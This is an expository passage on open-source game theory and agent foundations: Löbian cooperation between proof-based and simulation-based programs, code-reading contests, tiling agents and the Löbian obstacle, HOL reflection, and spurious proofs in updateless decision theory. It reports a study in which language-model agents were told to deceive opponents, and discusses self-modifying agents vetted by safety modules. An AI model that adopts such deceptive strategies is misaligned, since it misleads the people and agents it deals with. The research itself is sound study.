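With ε = 0.05, the chance of exactly n nested simulations is 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ, and the average number is (1 − ε)/ε = 19. About one match in a hundred has 90 or more nested simulations, but the chain of simulations ends with probability 1.

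The program is slightly exploitable. It cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time, so with the payoffs used earlier (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for its opponent), it averages 0.95 and DefectBot averages 1.1. DefectBot would have received 2 by cooperating, so it does worse by defecting. No opponent can gain by defecting as long as ε is at most one half.

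Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The random exit corresponds to the first round. The same construction turns other strategies of this kind into programs for one-shot games, and the resulting programs keep properties of the original strategies.

Simulation also explains why the audiences' intuition was so strong. They reasoned correctly about simulation but applied the result to proof. If the random exit leads to defection instead, the last program in the chain defects, the others copy it, and both players always defect. In a chain of simulations, then, both players make whichever move the program makes without evidence. With proof search, two copies of FairBot cooperate even though FairBot defects by default.

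It is unclear which method needs less computation. Filan objects that simulation is wasteful because a smaller ε means a longer chain, whereas the length of the Löb proof is fixed. Oesterheld replies that a compiler could recognize the pattern and draw the depth at random without running the chain. The amount of computation simulation needs is known, but nobody has calculated the threshold for proof search.

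Simulation has an advantage against opponents that are hard to analyze, because it only requires running them. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

The method may fail to halt when a program needs more than one simulation. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that Oesterheld's construction does not generally extend to games with more than two players. In a three-player game, for example, each program might simulate both of the others, and each simulation would start two more. If h is the probability that such a program halts, then h = ε + (1 − ε)h², because the program halts only if it exits without simulating or if both simulations halt. For ε = 0.05, it halts only about 5% of the time. A two-player program that compared how its opponent responds to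 cooperation and to defection could have the same problem.

Like the original FairBot, Oesterheld's program cooperates with CooperateBot. Filan finds this sad, but Oesterheld doubts that it is always a mistake. A strategic designer might choose at random between CooperateBot, a second program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot, and further programs that each test how an agent treats the previous one. An agent facing CooperateBot could then be in a test run by another program, and defecting would lose it that program's cooperation. So whether to exploit an unconditional cooperator depends on who wrote it and why, which an agent can't learn by simulating the program or proving how it behaves.

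### When a prover meets a simulator

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves that proof-based FairBot and a simulation-based program cooperate with each other. Designers therefore don't have to agree beforehand on whether to use proofs or simulations.

1. By FairBot's code, □S → F.
2. By the simulator's code, F → S, since it either cooperates outright or copies a cooperator.
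3. So □S → S, and by Löb's theorem S has a proof. FairBot finds it and cooperates, and so does the simulator.

Löb's theorem applies here although only one of the programs searches for proofs. For simplicity, Oesterheld mostly ignores the limit on proof length.

He gets the same result for a program from Critch and colleagues that searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This program doesn't need Löb's theorem to cooperate with a copy of itself, because both halves of the sentence are then the same claim.

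The original PrudentBot defects against the simulator because it requires proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and the simulator cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version accepts a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, so it cooperates with the simulator if θ is at most 1 − ε, or 0.95 in the example. With this change, any two of the four programs cooperate, and neither designer can gain by switching to another program.

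Oesterheld replaced proof with simulation in the same problem, and the agents still cooperated, even when one used proof and the other used simulation. This is good evidence that cooperation through readable code doesn't depend on provability logic. The self-fulfilling proof is specific to the proof-based method. Both methods assume that the displayed code is the code that runs, so their agreement doesn't support that assumption.

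### Contests between people's programs

Contests in which programs can read each other's code have produced much cruder programs than the theory describes. Alex Mennen ran an early one on LessWrong and published the scores in *Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament Results*. The 21 entries were written in Scheme. Margaret Sy won with 39 points, and the next two entries scored 38 and 36. All three ignored the opponent's code and moved at random, Sy's with a bias towards defection.

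Luck affected the ranking a lot. Three entries that behaved identically, always cooperating, scored 24, 26 and 28. When a commenter reran the tournament 100 times, each of them averaged about 26.1, and Sy's program dropped to third place. According to another commenter, the new runner-up was a DefectBot with more complicated code.

Entrants who discussed their methods mentioned simulation and static analysis of code, but not proof search. One had written a simulator that crashed whenever its opponent used a standard Scheme function. Others had prepared for more sophisticated opponents than they met. A commenter cited Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine how arbitrary programs behave, and concluded that analysis is sure to work only on opponents written to be easy to analyze. Bounded FairBots have the same limitation, since they cooperate only when they can verify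 that their opponent will.

Filan took part in a later contest on the prediction-market site Manifold. Entries had to be very short JavaScript programs, and the rules disqualified any that took too long to run. Many programs searched the opponent's text for a snippet that would mean cooperation if it stood alone. Filan thought this didn't quite make sense but was better than nothing under the constraints. People could submit up to three programs and bet on the winner. Filan realized afterwards that the best plan under these rules was to enter two programs that helped a third and bet on the third.

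The two contests mainly showed that it is hard to write a program that determines what arbitrary code does, and that entrants with limited time take shortcuts. Neither contest tested the theorems.

### Language models that write the programs

Language models make such programs easier to write, and can also read them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tested how well models could read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict from the code whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct when the names of the programs were hidden. Its accuracy was still 84% after the researchers replaced nearly all names in the code with meaningless strings. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict.

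In their second experiment, agents based on the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds of a game and could read its opponent's code. Both agents then saw the code and the results, and wrote new programs. A run had ten such cycles, and the researchers did ten runs for each pairing. They told some agents only to maximize their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and can take each other's coins.

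Agents of every type generally scored best against the cooperative ones, but exploitation was moderate. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to simulate evolution in a mixed population, the pure score-maximizers took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were each stable. Access to code therefore didn't guarantee a good outcome. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite a 2020 study by A. Hutter in which transparent reinforcement-learning agents failed to settle on cooperation.

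These results show no sign of anything like Löb's theorem. The programs did not search for proofs, and the researchers did no formal verification. The programs used their opponents' code most in the first cycle and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's past moves. Repeated play is enough to explain this kind of cooperation. The closest thing to mutual modelling was a deceptive agent's program for the Coin Game, which simulated its opponent's reply to each possible move on the assumption that the opponent was greedy.

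The reading test doesn't involve mutual prediction either, because the unconditional cooperator never reads anyone's code. A test of the Löb argument would need separately written programs that play a single round, with no shared history, and cooperate because they expect each other to cooperate.

Something looser than proof might still play the same role. Filan takes the proofs to stand for agents' well-founded beliefs about each other, and hopes that a relaxed form of Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs. Oesterheld also reads the proofs as a metaphor, somewhat removed from how real systems would operate. Critch and colleagues specify that the argument needs agents that can express claims about numbers and programs, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and represent those derivations and the resources they require. They regard these abilities as features of general intelligence. A language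 model can write sentences that do all three, but this doesn't show that its choices depend on such derivations as strictly as FairBot's move depends on a proof.

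## Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

FairBot has to prove only that its opponent cooperates, but an agent that builds a successor has to approve many choices that it can't work out in advance. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models this situation with a chain of agents, each of which approves the construction of a very similar one. "Tiling" refers to this repeating pattern, like tiles on a floor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff refined the work at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano, and at another in April 2013.

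In the model, the world is deterministic, the agent has a complete description of it, and nothing outside interferes. The agent either achieves its goal or fails, with no partial success. It takes an action only if it has proved that the action leads to the goal, and the same rule applies to building a successor. According to LessWrong's entry on tiling agents, trusting a later agent in this setting means being able to prove that whatever it concludes will be true.

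A good example is an operating system whose goal is never to overwrite a certain file, but which can rewrite its own code, including the part that protects the file. The example appears in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), a set of assessments the foundation gathered while considering a grant to MIRI.

### Why approval requires soundness

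S is the proof system the present version of the operating system uses, and T is the one the new version will use. G is the statement that the file stays intact. For each action b available to the new version, b → G means that if the new version takes b, the file stays intact. The new version can also do nothing, which is safe.

1. The new version acts only on proof, and the present version can see this from the code. So S proves b → □_T(b → G), where □_T means "provable in T".
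2. To approve the new version, the present one must show that the file survives whatever the new version does. S therefore has to prove b → G for every b.
3. Step 1 shows only that if the new version takes b, T has a proof of b → G. To conclude b → G itself, S also needs □_T(b → G) → (b → G).
4. Given that formula, S proves b → G, and the present version can install its replacement.

The formula in step 3 is an instance of T's soundness schema. The present version of the agent needs one for every action, because it can't predict which actions will come up.

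Now suppose both versions use the same system, so that T is S. By Löb's theorem, S proves □_S(b → G) → (b → G) only if it already proves b → G. The general argument then adds nothing to checking the actions one by one. For the action of overwriting the file, b → G means that the new version never does it. The new version would overwrite the file only if S had a proof of something false, so ruling this out requires trusting S. Because of this problem, known as the Löbian obstacle, the present version can't use the general argument to approve a replacement with the same axioms, rule and goal, even an exact copy.

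An agent's own future self is a successor too. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Christiano gave the example of an agent offered ten dollars to destroy itself. If the agent can't show that its later choices will be good, it can't prove that surviving is worth more than the ten dollars.

### A chain of three generations

The four-step argument does work if S is stronger than T. Let T₀ be PA, T₁ be PA plus the soundness schema for PA, and T₂ be T₁ plus the soundness schema for T₁. (T₁ includes the earlier system PA+1, whose one extra axiom is an instance of PA's soundness schema.) All three systems prove only truths about the natural numbers.

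| Version | Searches for proofs in | Can approve a successor that uses |
|---|---|---|
| First | T₂ | T₁ or PA |
| Second | T₁ | PA |
| Third | PA | Only something weaker than PA |

The first version is deciding whether to install the second, which will install the third only if T₁ proves that this keeps the file safe. T₂ contains the soundness schema for T₁, so the first version can infer that if such a proof exists, the file will be safe. The second version reasons the same way about the third, because T₁ contains the soundness schema for PA. To approve a copy of itself, the third version would need PA's soundness schema inside PA, which PA lacks. It can still do ordinary work, but it can't approve a successor that uses the same theory.

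One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers suggested a tower of this kind as an easy way out, since repeatedly adding such axioms allows any finite number of generations. The reviewer also suggested a modular agent that improves some of its components as long as they keep certain fairly weak properties. Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help. He conceded that finite towers help in a sense, but said that MIRI had no arithmetical agents it wanted to run. He explained that its researchers were interested in why the best available models of abstract reasoning couldn't handle self-reference, and weren't simply unwilling to pick a big number.

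The tower is a better engineering answer than this suggests. Starting a million levels up would cover about a million generations, and a designer can describe all those levels in a short program. But each generation has to accept fewer axioms than its parent, which is awkward because a self-improving agent should become a better reasoner.

### One system for every generation

Fallenstein's repair, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same system by leaving the number of levels unspecified. One version of it adds to PA a symbol K, which stands for some natural number, and the following axiom for every statement φ(K):

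□φ(K) → (K > 0 → φ(K − 1))

The box here means provability in the new system itself. So if the system proves a statement about K, one may conclude that the statement holds for K − 1. The agent's rule also changes, so that the agent now takes an action only if it has proved that the file will stay intact for the next K steps.

1. The new version takes an action only if the system proves that the file will then stay intact for K steps.
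2. By the added axiom, if K is greater than 0, the file really will stay intact for K − 1 steps.
3. Installing the new version takes one step and doesn't touch the file. One step and K − 1 more make K steps. If K is 0, there is nothing to show.
4. So the present version has proved that the file stays intact for K steps after it begins the installation, as its own rule requires.

Löb's theorem doesn't block this argument, because the statement inside the box is about K and the conclusion is about K − 1. The axioms are also safe to assume. When K is 0, they require nothing, so they hold. If they hold for some value of K, everything the system proves is true for that value, so the axioms also hold for the next value. They therefore hold for every value of K, and someone outside the chain can conclude that the file is safe for any number of steps.

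The agents in the chain can't draw that conclusion. Since the axioms hold when K is 0, the system can't prove that K is as large as 5, so an agent can't use this argument to show that the file will survive five steps after the handover. The agent approves its successor without being able to prove what a human observer can prove about both of them. The repair also works only for goals that can be divided into steps, such as keeping a file intact, and not for a goal that the agent has to reach eventually, with no deadline. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff likewise wrote that their technical methods could avoid the obstacle but only partially addressed the underlying puzzles of rational coherence.

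### The implementation in HOL

Higher-order logic (HOL) is the basis of a popular family of proof assistants, programs in which people write proofs that the computer checks. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" in one of them, HOL4. Benja Fallenstein was a research fellow at MIRI, and Ramana Kumar, of the University of Cambridge, was a major contributor to HOL.

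The user works in outer HOL, which contains a formal description of the same logic, called inner HOL. The principle rests on two results. Kumar and others had already proved that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL, where a model is a collection of objects that satisfies the axioms. The new work builds a particular model whose objects match those of outer HOL. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in this model and, because the objects match, also true in outer HOL.

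Most of the work went into matching outer HOL with inner HOL. The software takes an expression of outer HOL, such as the one for "the number after x", and writes its counterpart in inner HOL. It then proves that the counterpart's meaning in the model corresponds to the original, working up from the smallest parts of the expression. It can handle constants and types that users have defined, but not axioms they have added, because nothing guarantees that these are sound. The model also can't contain a copy of everything in outer HOL, because it would then have to contain the universe of sets from which Fallenstein and Kumar built it.

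By Gödel's theorem, HOL can't prove the principle without some further assumption. The 2015 paper assumes that HOL has a large enough type, which is intended to be equivalent to assuming that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets, whether by taking all the subsets of a set or by combining fewer than that many sets. The sets below such a size form a model of standard set theory, so standard set theory, if consistent, can't prove that one exists. Kumar had earlier shown that HOL contains a model of itself if it contains a model of set theory. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the 2015 paper derives the model of set theory from a simpler axiom.

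Outer HOL can use the assumption to justify trust in inner HOL, but inner HOL can't use it again to justify trust in a third copy. In the general result, as Open Philanthropy's external reviewer summarized it, a statement that inner HOL can prove using n inaccessible cardinals is true in outer HOL as long as n + 1 of them exist. A system that should survive n rounds of replacement starts with the assumption for n, and its successor has only the assumption for n − 1. The tower of arithmetical systems therefore reappears with cardinals as its levels. To let the same reasoning justify replacement repeatedly, Fallenstein and Kumar extended the principle to model polymorphism, a relative of the method with K, but this requires an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

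The external reviewer knew of no earlier computer system that supported arbitrarily deep towers of this kind in a general-purpose logic. Specialists already knew that such a system would need levels, and Bruno Barras had used inaccessible cardinals for this purpose in the proof assistant Coq. The reviewer credited Fallenstein and Kumar with seeing the connection to self-updating software and building the first working machinery. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people had the background to start such a project immediately, and that one of them could complete the implementation in well under a year.

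Self-updating programs motivated the paper, but Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't verified one, so the approach might still fail at scale in ways nobody could predict. They also seemed to have no executable proof checker inside HOL. They had defined what counts as a proof, but a program that receives an update with a proof attached must be able to check that proof. The reviewer recommended a follow-on project built around one specific piece of software, with a benefit that expert developers who had never used a proof assistant could understand.

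Soares agreed with this assessment. Kumar was leading a follow-on project with support from the Future of Life Institute, but it was going slowly because HOL itself needed development. Soares said MIRI's aim was to encourage program verification researchers to develop tools for safety-critical systems that adapt, which he didn't expect them to do by default. He denied that MIRI wanted to build AI systems out of theorem provers. The implementation is good evidence that the logical repair works in detail, but without a verified self-updating program, it is little evidence that anyone who builds one will need the repair.

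### Easy-to-verify successors and the millionth descendant

Steinhardt's 2013 comment criticizing modal agents also attacked the Löbian obstacle. He thought MIRI had not considered the problem concretely enough, and he gave two counterexamples. The first was that people predict their own future behaviour perfectly well despite Löb's theorem, and he had seen no argument that AI systems should be different. The second was that program analysts routinely prove facts about programs, although no general method can do so for every program.

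Steinhardt then sketched how an agent might improve itself safely. Suppose the agent chooses its actions with one function and considers replacing it with another. To do so safely, it must prove that from some point on, the new function will always earn more utility than the old one would have. This is probably undecidable for arbitrary functions, but the agent can choose to propose functions that are easy to analyze. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many regions and record which regions might lead to which others, including a transition whenever in doubt. The question then concerns a finite diagram, so a computer can decide it. Steinhardt noted that such techniques had been extraordinarily successful with fairly complex systems. Alternatively, the agent could require a safety proof with every proposed change.

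A specialist in program semantics objected that undecidability causes trouble in that field all the time. Researchers deal with it by designing methods, and even whole programming languages, that exclude the troublesome programs. This corrects Steinhardt's claim about practice but supports his proposal to choose programs that one can analyze.

Fallenstein replied that the Löbian argument is about one particular successor, which acts only on proofs in the same system, so the obstacle had nothing to do with undecidability. MIRI's work had started with the requirement that every change come with a proof of safety. Steinhardt considered that requirement safe because he believed that a change with a proof of safety is safe, but an agent with the requirement built in can't use that reasoning about its successor.

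Fallenstein imagined a chain of a million machines, each building the next. The machine that builds the last one is far more intelligent than the first and uses design principles that the first doesn't understand. Nobody can verify the last machine by inspecting its code at the start. Instead, the first machine has to reason that the last will be safe because every machine in the chain will have built only a safe successor. Existing verification tools can show, for example, that a loop ends because a counter goes down on every pass. Fallenstein saw no obvious way to extend them to show that a program will reason correctly about a program it creates.

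The two arguments apply to different successors. Steinhardt's diagram works when the parent can list in advance the kinds of thing its successor might do, but not when the parent can't describe its descendant's abilities. The need for proof in the second case depends on a further premise about confidence. Fallenstein illustrated it with an emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes to itself while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected the emulation either to end up with different values or to realize how much confidence each change requires and stop. If a billion changes carry independent risks, a 99% chance that they all succeed requires the chance of a mistake in each to be about 1 in 100 billion. Fallenstein knew of no way to reach such confidence except formally verified proof.

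A formal proof wouldn't be enough to achieve an error rate of 1 in 100 billion either. It shows that a program is safe if the hardware works as described, the description of the world is accurate, and the formal goal captures what the designers wanted. Making those assumptions that reliable is as hard as making the emulation's informal judgment that reliable. The issue doesn't arise in the tiling model because its agent has a complete and correct description of its world. This is a large omission, since the argument for using proofs is that they provide extreme confidence.

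Another participant gave a more everyday example. An AI controls a robot arm in a box that contains baking ingredients and a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The AI is then also allowed to rewrite its own code, and it proposes replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one. Would the module really have to veto that change?

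That depends on what the module has to prove. Under the rule in the tiling model, it must prove that the rewritten AI will never press the button. Even if it proves that the two routines always give the same results, this shows only that the new AI is exactly as safe as the old one, and the module can't prove that the old one is safe. If it may instead approve any change that provably makes things no worse, the proof that the routines are equivalent is enough to accept the new one. Steinhardt's proposal used a similar comparison, asking whether the new function would do better than the old. For small repairs, then, the obstacle arises only because the rule demands an absolute guarantee. The comparison stops helping when the new version acts on proofs that the old one would never have found, because the old version must again trust those proofs to judge whether acting on them is an improvement.

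Fallenstein eventually tried to state the disagreement in terms both could accept, asking whether Steinhardt thought there was probably some way of reasoning, closer to human thought than to formal logic, that Löb's theorem didn't affect and that was still safe enough for self-modification. Steinhardt answered that this was essentially right, with some hedges. Fallenstein thought such a method was possible but not very likely, and doubted that AI researchers would find a safe one by accident.

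### An impossibility proof without a positive theory

Christiano took a position between the two. He agreed that real agents will probably not use logic in the naive way, and that this limits the relevance of the impossibility proof. But he thought the theory still had a gap, because no formal framework could express the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", although people rely on something like it all the time. He wrote that replacing proof with probability softened the negative results, but that nobody yet had a positive one. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) describe the same gap in *Understanding Trust*. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and add that he had no positive tiling result. They sketch some positive results for agents that maximize expected utility.

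A reader of the tiling paper asked Christiano why the gap mattered, since evolution had produced people who overcome the obstacle and ordinary AI development would presumably do the same. The reader argued that either the problem would never come up, or the builders of advanced AI would have to solve it to make their systems work at all. Christiano replied that people might build powerful systems without understanding them. For instance, someone could develop neural networks by trial and error without any concept of probability, but a theory of probability would still help predict what the networks do. This is a good reason to want a theory of reflective reasoning, but a weaker reason to start from Löb's theorem. Christiano granted that working directly on the theorem's problem might be less productive than studying reflective reasoning in general.

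Yudkowsky claimed less in that discussion than his critics tended to assume. He expected problems with self-reference in general to be dangerous, because they could destabilize an agent's goals when it modified itself. He did not consider the Löb problem a top-priority danger, but he valued it because it was exact enough to work on.

In a later essay, *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano gave the subject less priority. He accepted that reflective reasoning raises open philosophical questions, but he expected any reasoner of human ability to treat improving itself as one more decision under uncertainty about logic. He therefore thought developers would probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or could leave it to that AI.

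One of Open Philanthropy's internal reviewers endorsed that essay in 2016. He expected the difficulty to disappear for agents that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability on the kind of evidence people use. He also doubted that anyone would understand the reasoning of practical AI systems well enough to prove much about it. Still, he thought that anyone who found the answer obvious had probably not engaged with the case in favour. A second internal reviewer called the HOL paper the most impressive MIRI work he knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research. He expected agents to reason heuristically and use logic where it helps.

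Soares replied that a heuristic probably won't work well if it approximates an ideal method that wouldn't work, and that paradoxes of self-reference aren't confined to systems based on logic. The argument assumes that practical self-trust approximates proof. A person who trusts her own judgment because it has usually been right is not approximating a proof of soundness, so Löb's theorem doesn't undermine her trust.

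Soares largely agreed with the first reviewer, and also expected that principled probabilistic reasoning wouldn't have the same problem. He observed that people more or less trust themselves most of the time, and said MIRI wanted to turn this intuition into a formal theory. He cited its forthcoming work on logical induction as progress. So by 2016, MIRI and its reviewers both expected the obstacle, in the form Löb's theorem gives it, to be an artifact of using proof as the standard of belief. The remaining disagreement, as Soares saw it, was that he thought aligning very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning would be harder, and using basic research to influence which kind of AI comes first would be easier.

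### The attempt to dissolve the obstacle in 2021

The 2021 LessWrong post "Escaping the Löbian Obstacle" argued that the problem had never been real. Anyone who draws conclusions about the world from a formal logic must already believe that the logic is sound. This belief concerns how the symbols relate to the world, so it isn't a theorem of the logic. But it applies to every valid proof, whoever found it. An agent can therefore accept its successor's proofs for the same reason it accepts its own.

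A critic asked what the agent would do differently as a result. If the agent reasons with its logic L and also believes that L is sound, it is in effect using a stronger system, much as T₁ is stronger than PA. It can trust agents that use only L, but not agents that share its belief about L, so it still can't trust itself. If the belief must also cover itself, the combined system is inconsistent by Löb's theorem. The critic kept asking for the design of an agent to which the original proof didn't apply, and complained that reinterpreting a theorem doesn't remove its consequences.

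The proposer answered that the successor doesn't need any beliefs about soundness. It could produce valid proofs in L by manipulating symbols, and only its parent would need to trust that L is sound. This is correct for a successor that only searches for proofs, and it is useful because the successor may search much faster than its parent. But it is the first step of the finite tower. A successor that has to decide whether to build its own successor also needs to trust that L is sound.

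A design that meets the critic's demand would have to change the rule for acting. For example, the operating system could take an action if L proves either that the action leaves the file intact or that it only installs a program with this same rule. Each version could then install the next without proving that L is sound. Assuming L is sound, the designer can show from outside that the file stays safe through any number of generations. But the operating system accepts its successors because the designer wrote a rule that permits them, not because it has derived their safety from its goal. The permission also covers only successors with the same rule. A later version could search for proofs more cleverly, but the rule would not allow it to adopt a better standard of evidence than proof in L, even if it found one.

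## Judging actions the agent will not take

If the agent choosing between the five-dollar bill and the ten-dollar bill is a deterministic program, its code already determines which one it will take. It is then unclear what it means to say how much the agent would have received if it had taken the other bill.

### A meaning for "could"

Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) turned this into an exact problem. A world program runs an agent program and returns a utility, a number measuring how good the result is. The agent can read the code of both programs. The task is to write an agent that gets as much utility as possible from worlds its designer has never seen. *Controlling Constant Programs* points out that this is an odd control problem. An outcome normally depends explicitly on some control variable, but the world program takes no input, so its output is fixed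 from the start.

Slepnev's agent looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form

A = a → U = u

where A is the agent's action and U is the world's output. It then takes the action with the highest proven u. In this model, "I could get u by doing a" means that the agent has proved the corresponding conditional.

Slepnev's example was Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either the second of two boxes or both. A predictor puts $1,000 in the first box, and puts $1,000,000 in the second only if it predicts that the agent will take the second box alone. In his version, the world program makes the prediction by running the agent's code, so that code appears in the program twice. The agent can prove from the world program's code that taking only the second box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so it takes only the second. The agent also can't overrate an option.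 If it proved that taking both boxes yields $2,000,000, it would take both and receive less, so it would have proved a false statement.

A commenter asked why the agent shouldn't just replace every call to itself in the world program with a fixed action and run the result. Slepnev admitted that proof search adds little to this. It helps when the world contains a differently written program that provably acts as the agent does. Substitution would leave that program unchanged, but a proof can take it into account. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, also aims to account for such programs. An agent following UDT chooses as though it were fixing the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs.

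### How the agent comes to take the five

In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with being the first to point out that valid proofs could mislead such an agent. In the *Embedded Agency* version, which uses the two bills, the world pays 5 if the agent takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten. The agent searches for a proof that the five yields some amount x and the ten some smaller amount y. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. The rule looks harmless because the ten is in fact better.

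Let P be the statement (A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0).

1. Suppose PA proves P. Then a long enough search succeeds, and the agent takes the five.
2. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the ten, so the second half has a false premise. Logic counts a conditional with a false premise as true, so the second half is true as well.
4. Hence if PA proves P, P is true. This argument uses only the code of the two programs, so PA can carry it out, which means that PA proves □P → P.
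5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

What PA has proved is true, but the proof is spurious in the sense that it is available only because the agent leaves the ten, and the agent leaves the ten because of the proof. Searching for longer doesn't help, because it makes the agent more certain to find the proof. Steps 1 to 4 show only that taking the five would be self-consistent. Taking the ten for lack of a proof also looks self-consistent, but Löb's theorem rules it out, just as it implies that two copies of the lenient program CUPOD defect.

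The rule favours the five, because a proof can only lead the agent to take the five. *Embedded Agency* acknowledges this and considers a more even-handed agent, which looks for any proof of what each action yields and takes the better action. That agent's choice depends on the order in which it searches through proofs.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) shows how the search order can make an agent with a provability oracle take the worse action. For each action, the agent asks about the possible outcomes in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves follows from the action. Suppose it can take a five or a ten, the possible outcomes are 0, 5 and 10, and it takes the ten if the recorded outcomes tie. If it asks about 0 first for the ten and 5 first for the five, a proof that it won't take the ten would make it record 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, so it wouldn't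 take the ten. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that it won't. There are nine ways to choose which outcome it asks about first for each action. By Benson-Tilsen's theorem, the agent takes the five in two of them, where it asks about 0 first for the ten and either 5 or 10 first for the five.

An agent that tries short proofs first will take the 10 in this simple world, because the genuine proofs are very short. But if the world does a long calculation before it pays out the 10, a genuine proof has to work through that calculation, while a spurious proof can skip it and stay about as short as before. Slepnev adds that if the long calculation ends in a payment of 0, the agent may reject that option for a spurious reason and be right by luck.

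### Playing chicken with the universe

The standard repair is an extra rule, which the LessWrong contributor Vladimir Nesov formulated in April 2011. The agent first checks whether its formal system proves that the agent won't take some action. If so, the agent takes that action immediately. The rule became known as "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head straight for each other to see who swerves.

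Löb's theorem explains why such a perverse rule helps. Suppose an agent does the natural thing and leaves the ten whenever it finds a proof that it won't take it. If PA can prove this from the agent's code, then PA proves □(A ≠ 10) → A ≠ 10, and by Löb's theorem it also proves A ≠ 10. The agent then leaves the ten, however much it is worth. To keep an option open, the agent has to be designed to take that option if it finds a proof that it won't.

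The defiance never actually happens. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev combined the rule with an oracle for provability and showed what follows if the formal system proves only truths:

1. If the system proved that the agent won't take some action, the agent would take an action with such a proof against it. The system would have proved a falsehood, so no such proof exists.
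2. If the system proved two different outcomes for the same action, it would follow that the agent won't take that action. So each action has at most one provable outcome.
3. With the two bills, the honest conditionals follow from the world's code. They are therefore the only ones, and the agent takes the ten.

In general, the agent takes whichever action its formal system proves to be best, if there is one. Benson-Tilsen also showed that something like the rule is unavoidable for agents that check outcomes in a known order. The only order that guarantees the best result in every world checks the highest possible outcome first for each action. An action that PA had ruled out would then look as good as possible, and the agent would tend to take it.

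Besides the oracle, the guarantee requires a provable outcome for every action. If one is missing, Slepnev instructs the agent to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". Benson-Tilsen lists further problems. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it might delete the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to probabilities, because an agent that takes any action to which it assigns probability 0 may just assign such actions an infinitesimal probability instead.

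Nor does the rule remove every misleading conditional. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that it yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Since PA is consistent, action 1 ought to count as worth 10. Yet PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0:

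1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA proves that action 1 yields 10, which amounts to "if the agent takes action 1, PA is consistent".
2. PA can also prove that this proof exists, and hence that the agent takes action 1.
3. So PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and action 1 pays 0.

The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. Adding the chicken rule doesn't reliably help, because PA does not prove that the agent avoids action 1, so the rule doesn't apply. The Troll Bridge problem, covered in the next section, has a similar structure.

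### Modal updateless decision theory

Slepnev later restated the procedure in provability logic, and *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains the translation. Formulas replace the world and agent programs. The world's formula can refer to the agent's action directly, because the world runs the agent. The agent's formula can refer to the world only inside a box, because the agent can only prove things about the world. As with modal agents, the boxes guarantee a definite result, which one can work out level by level.

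One common form of modal UDT goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the actions in order and takes the first one that PA proves leads to that outcome. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes a default action.

With the two bills, the agent first looks for an action that provably yields 10. Suppose it considers the five first. PA could prove that taking the five yields 10 only by proving that the agent won't take the five. But the agent would then find the proof that the five yields 10 and take the five, so PA would have proved something false. There is no such proof, so the agent moves on to the ten, finds a proof that taking it yields 10, and takes it. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives the general argument that this order of search gets the best provably attainable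 outcome without a separate chicken rule.

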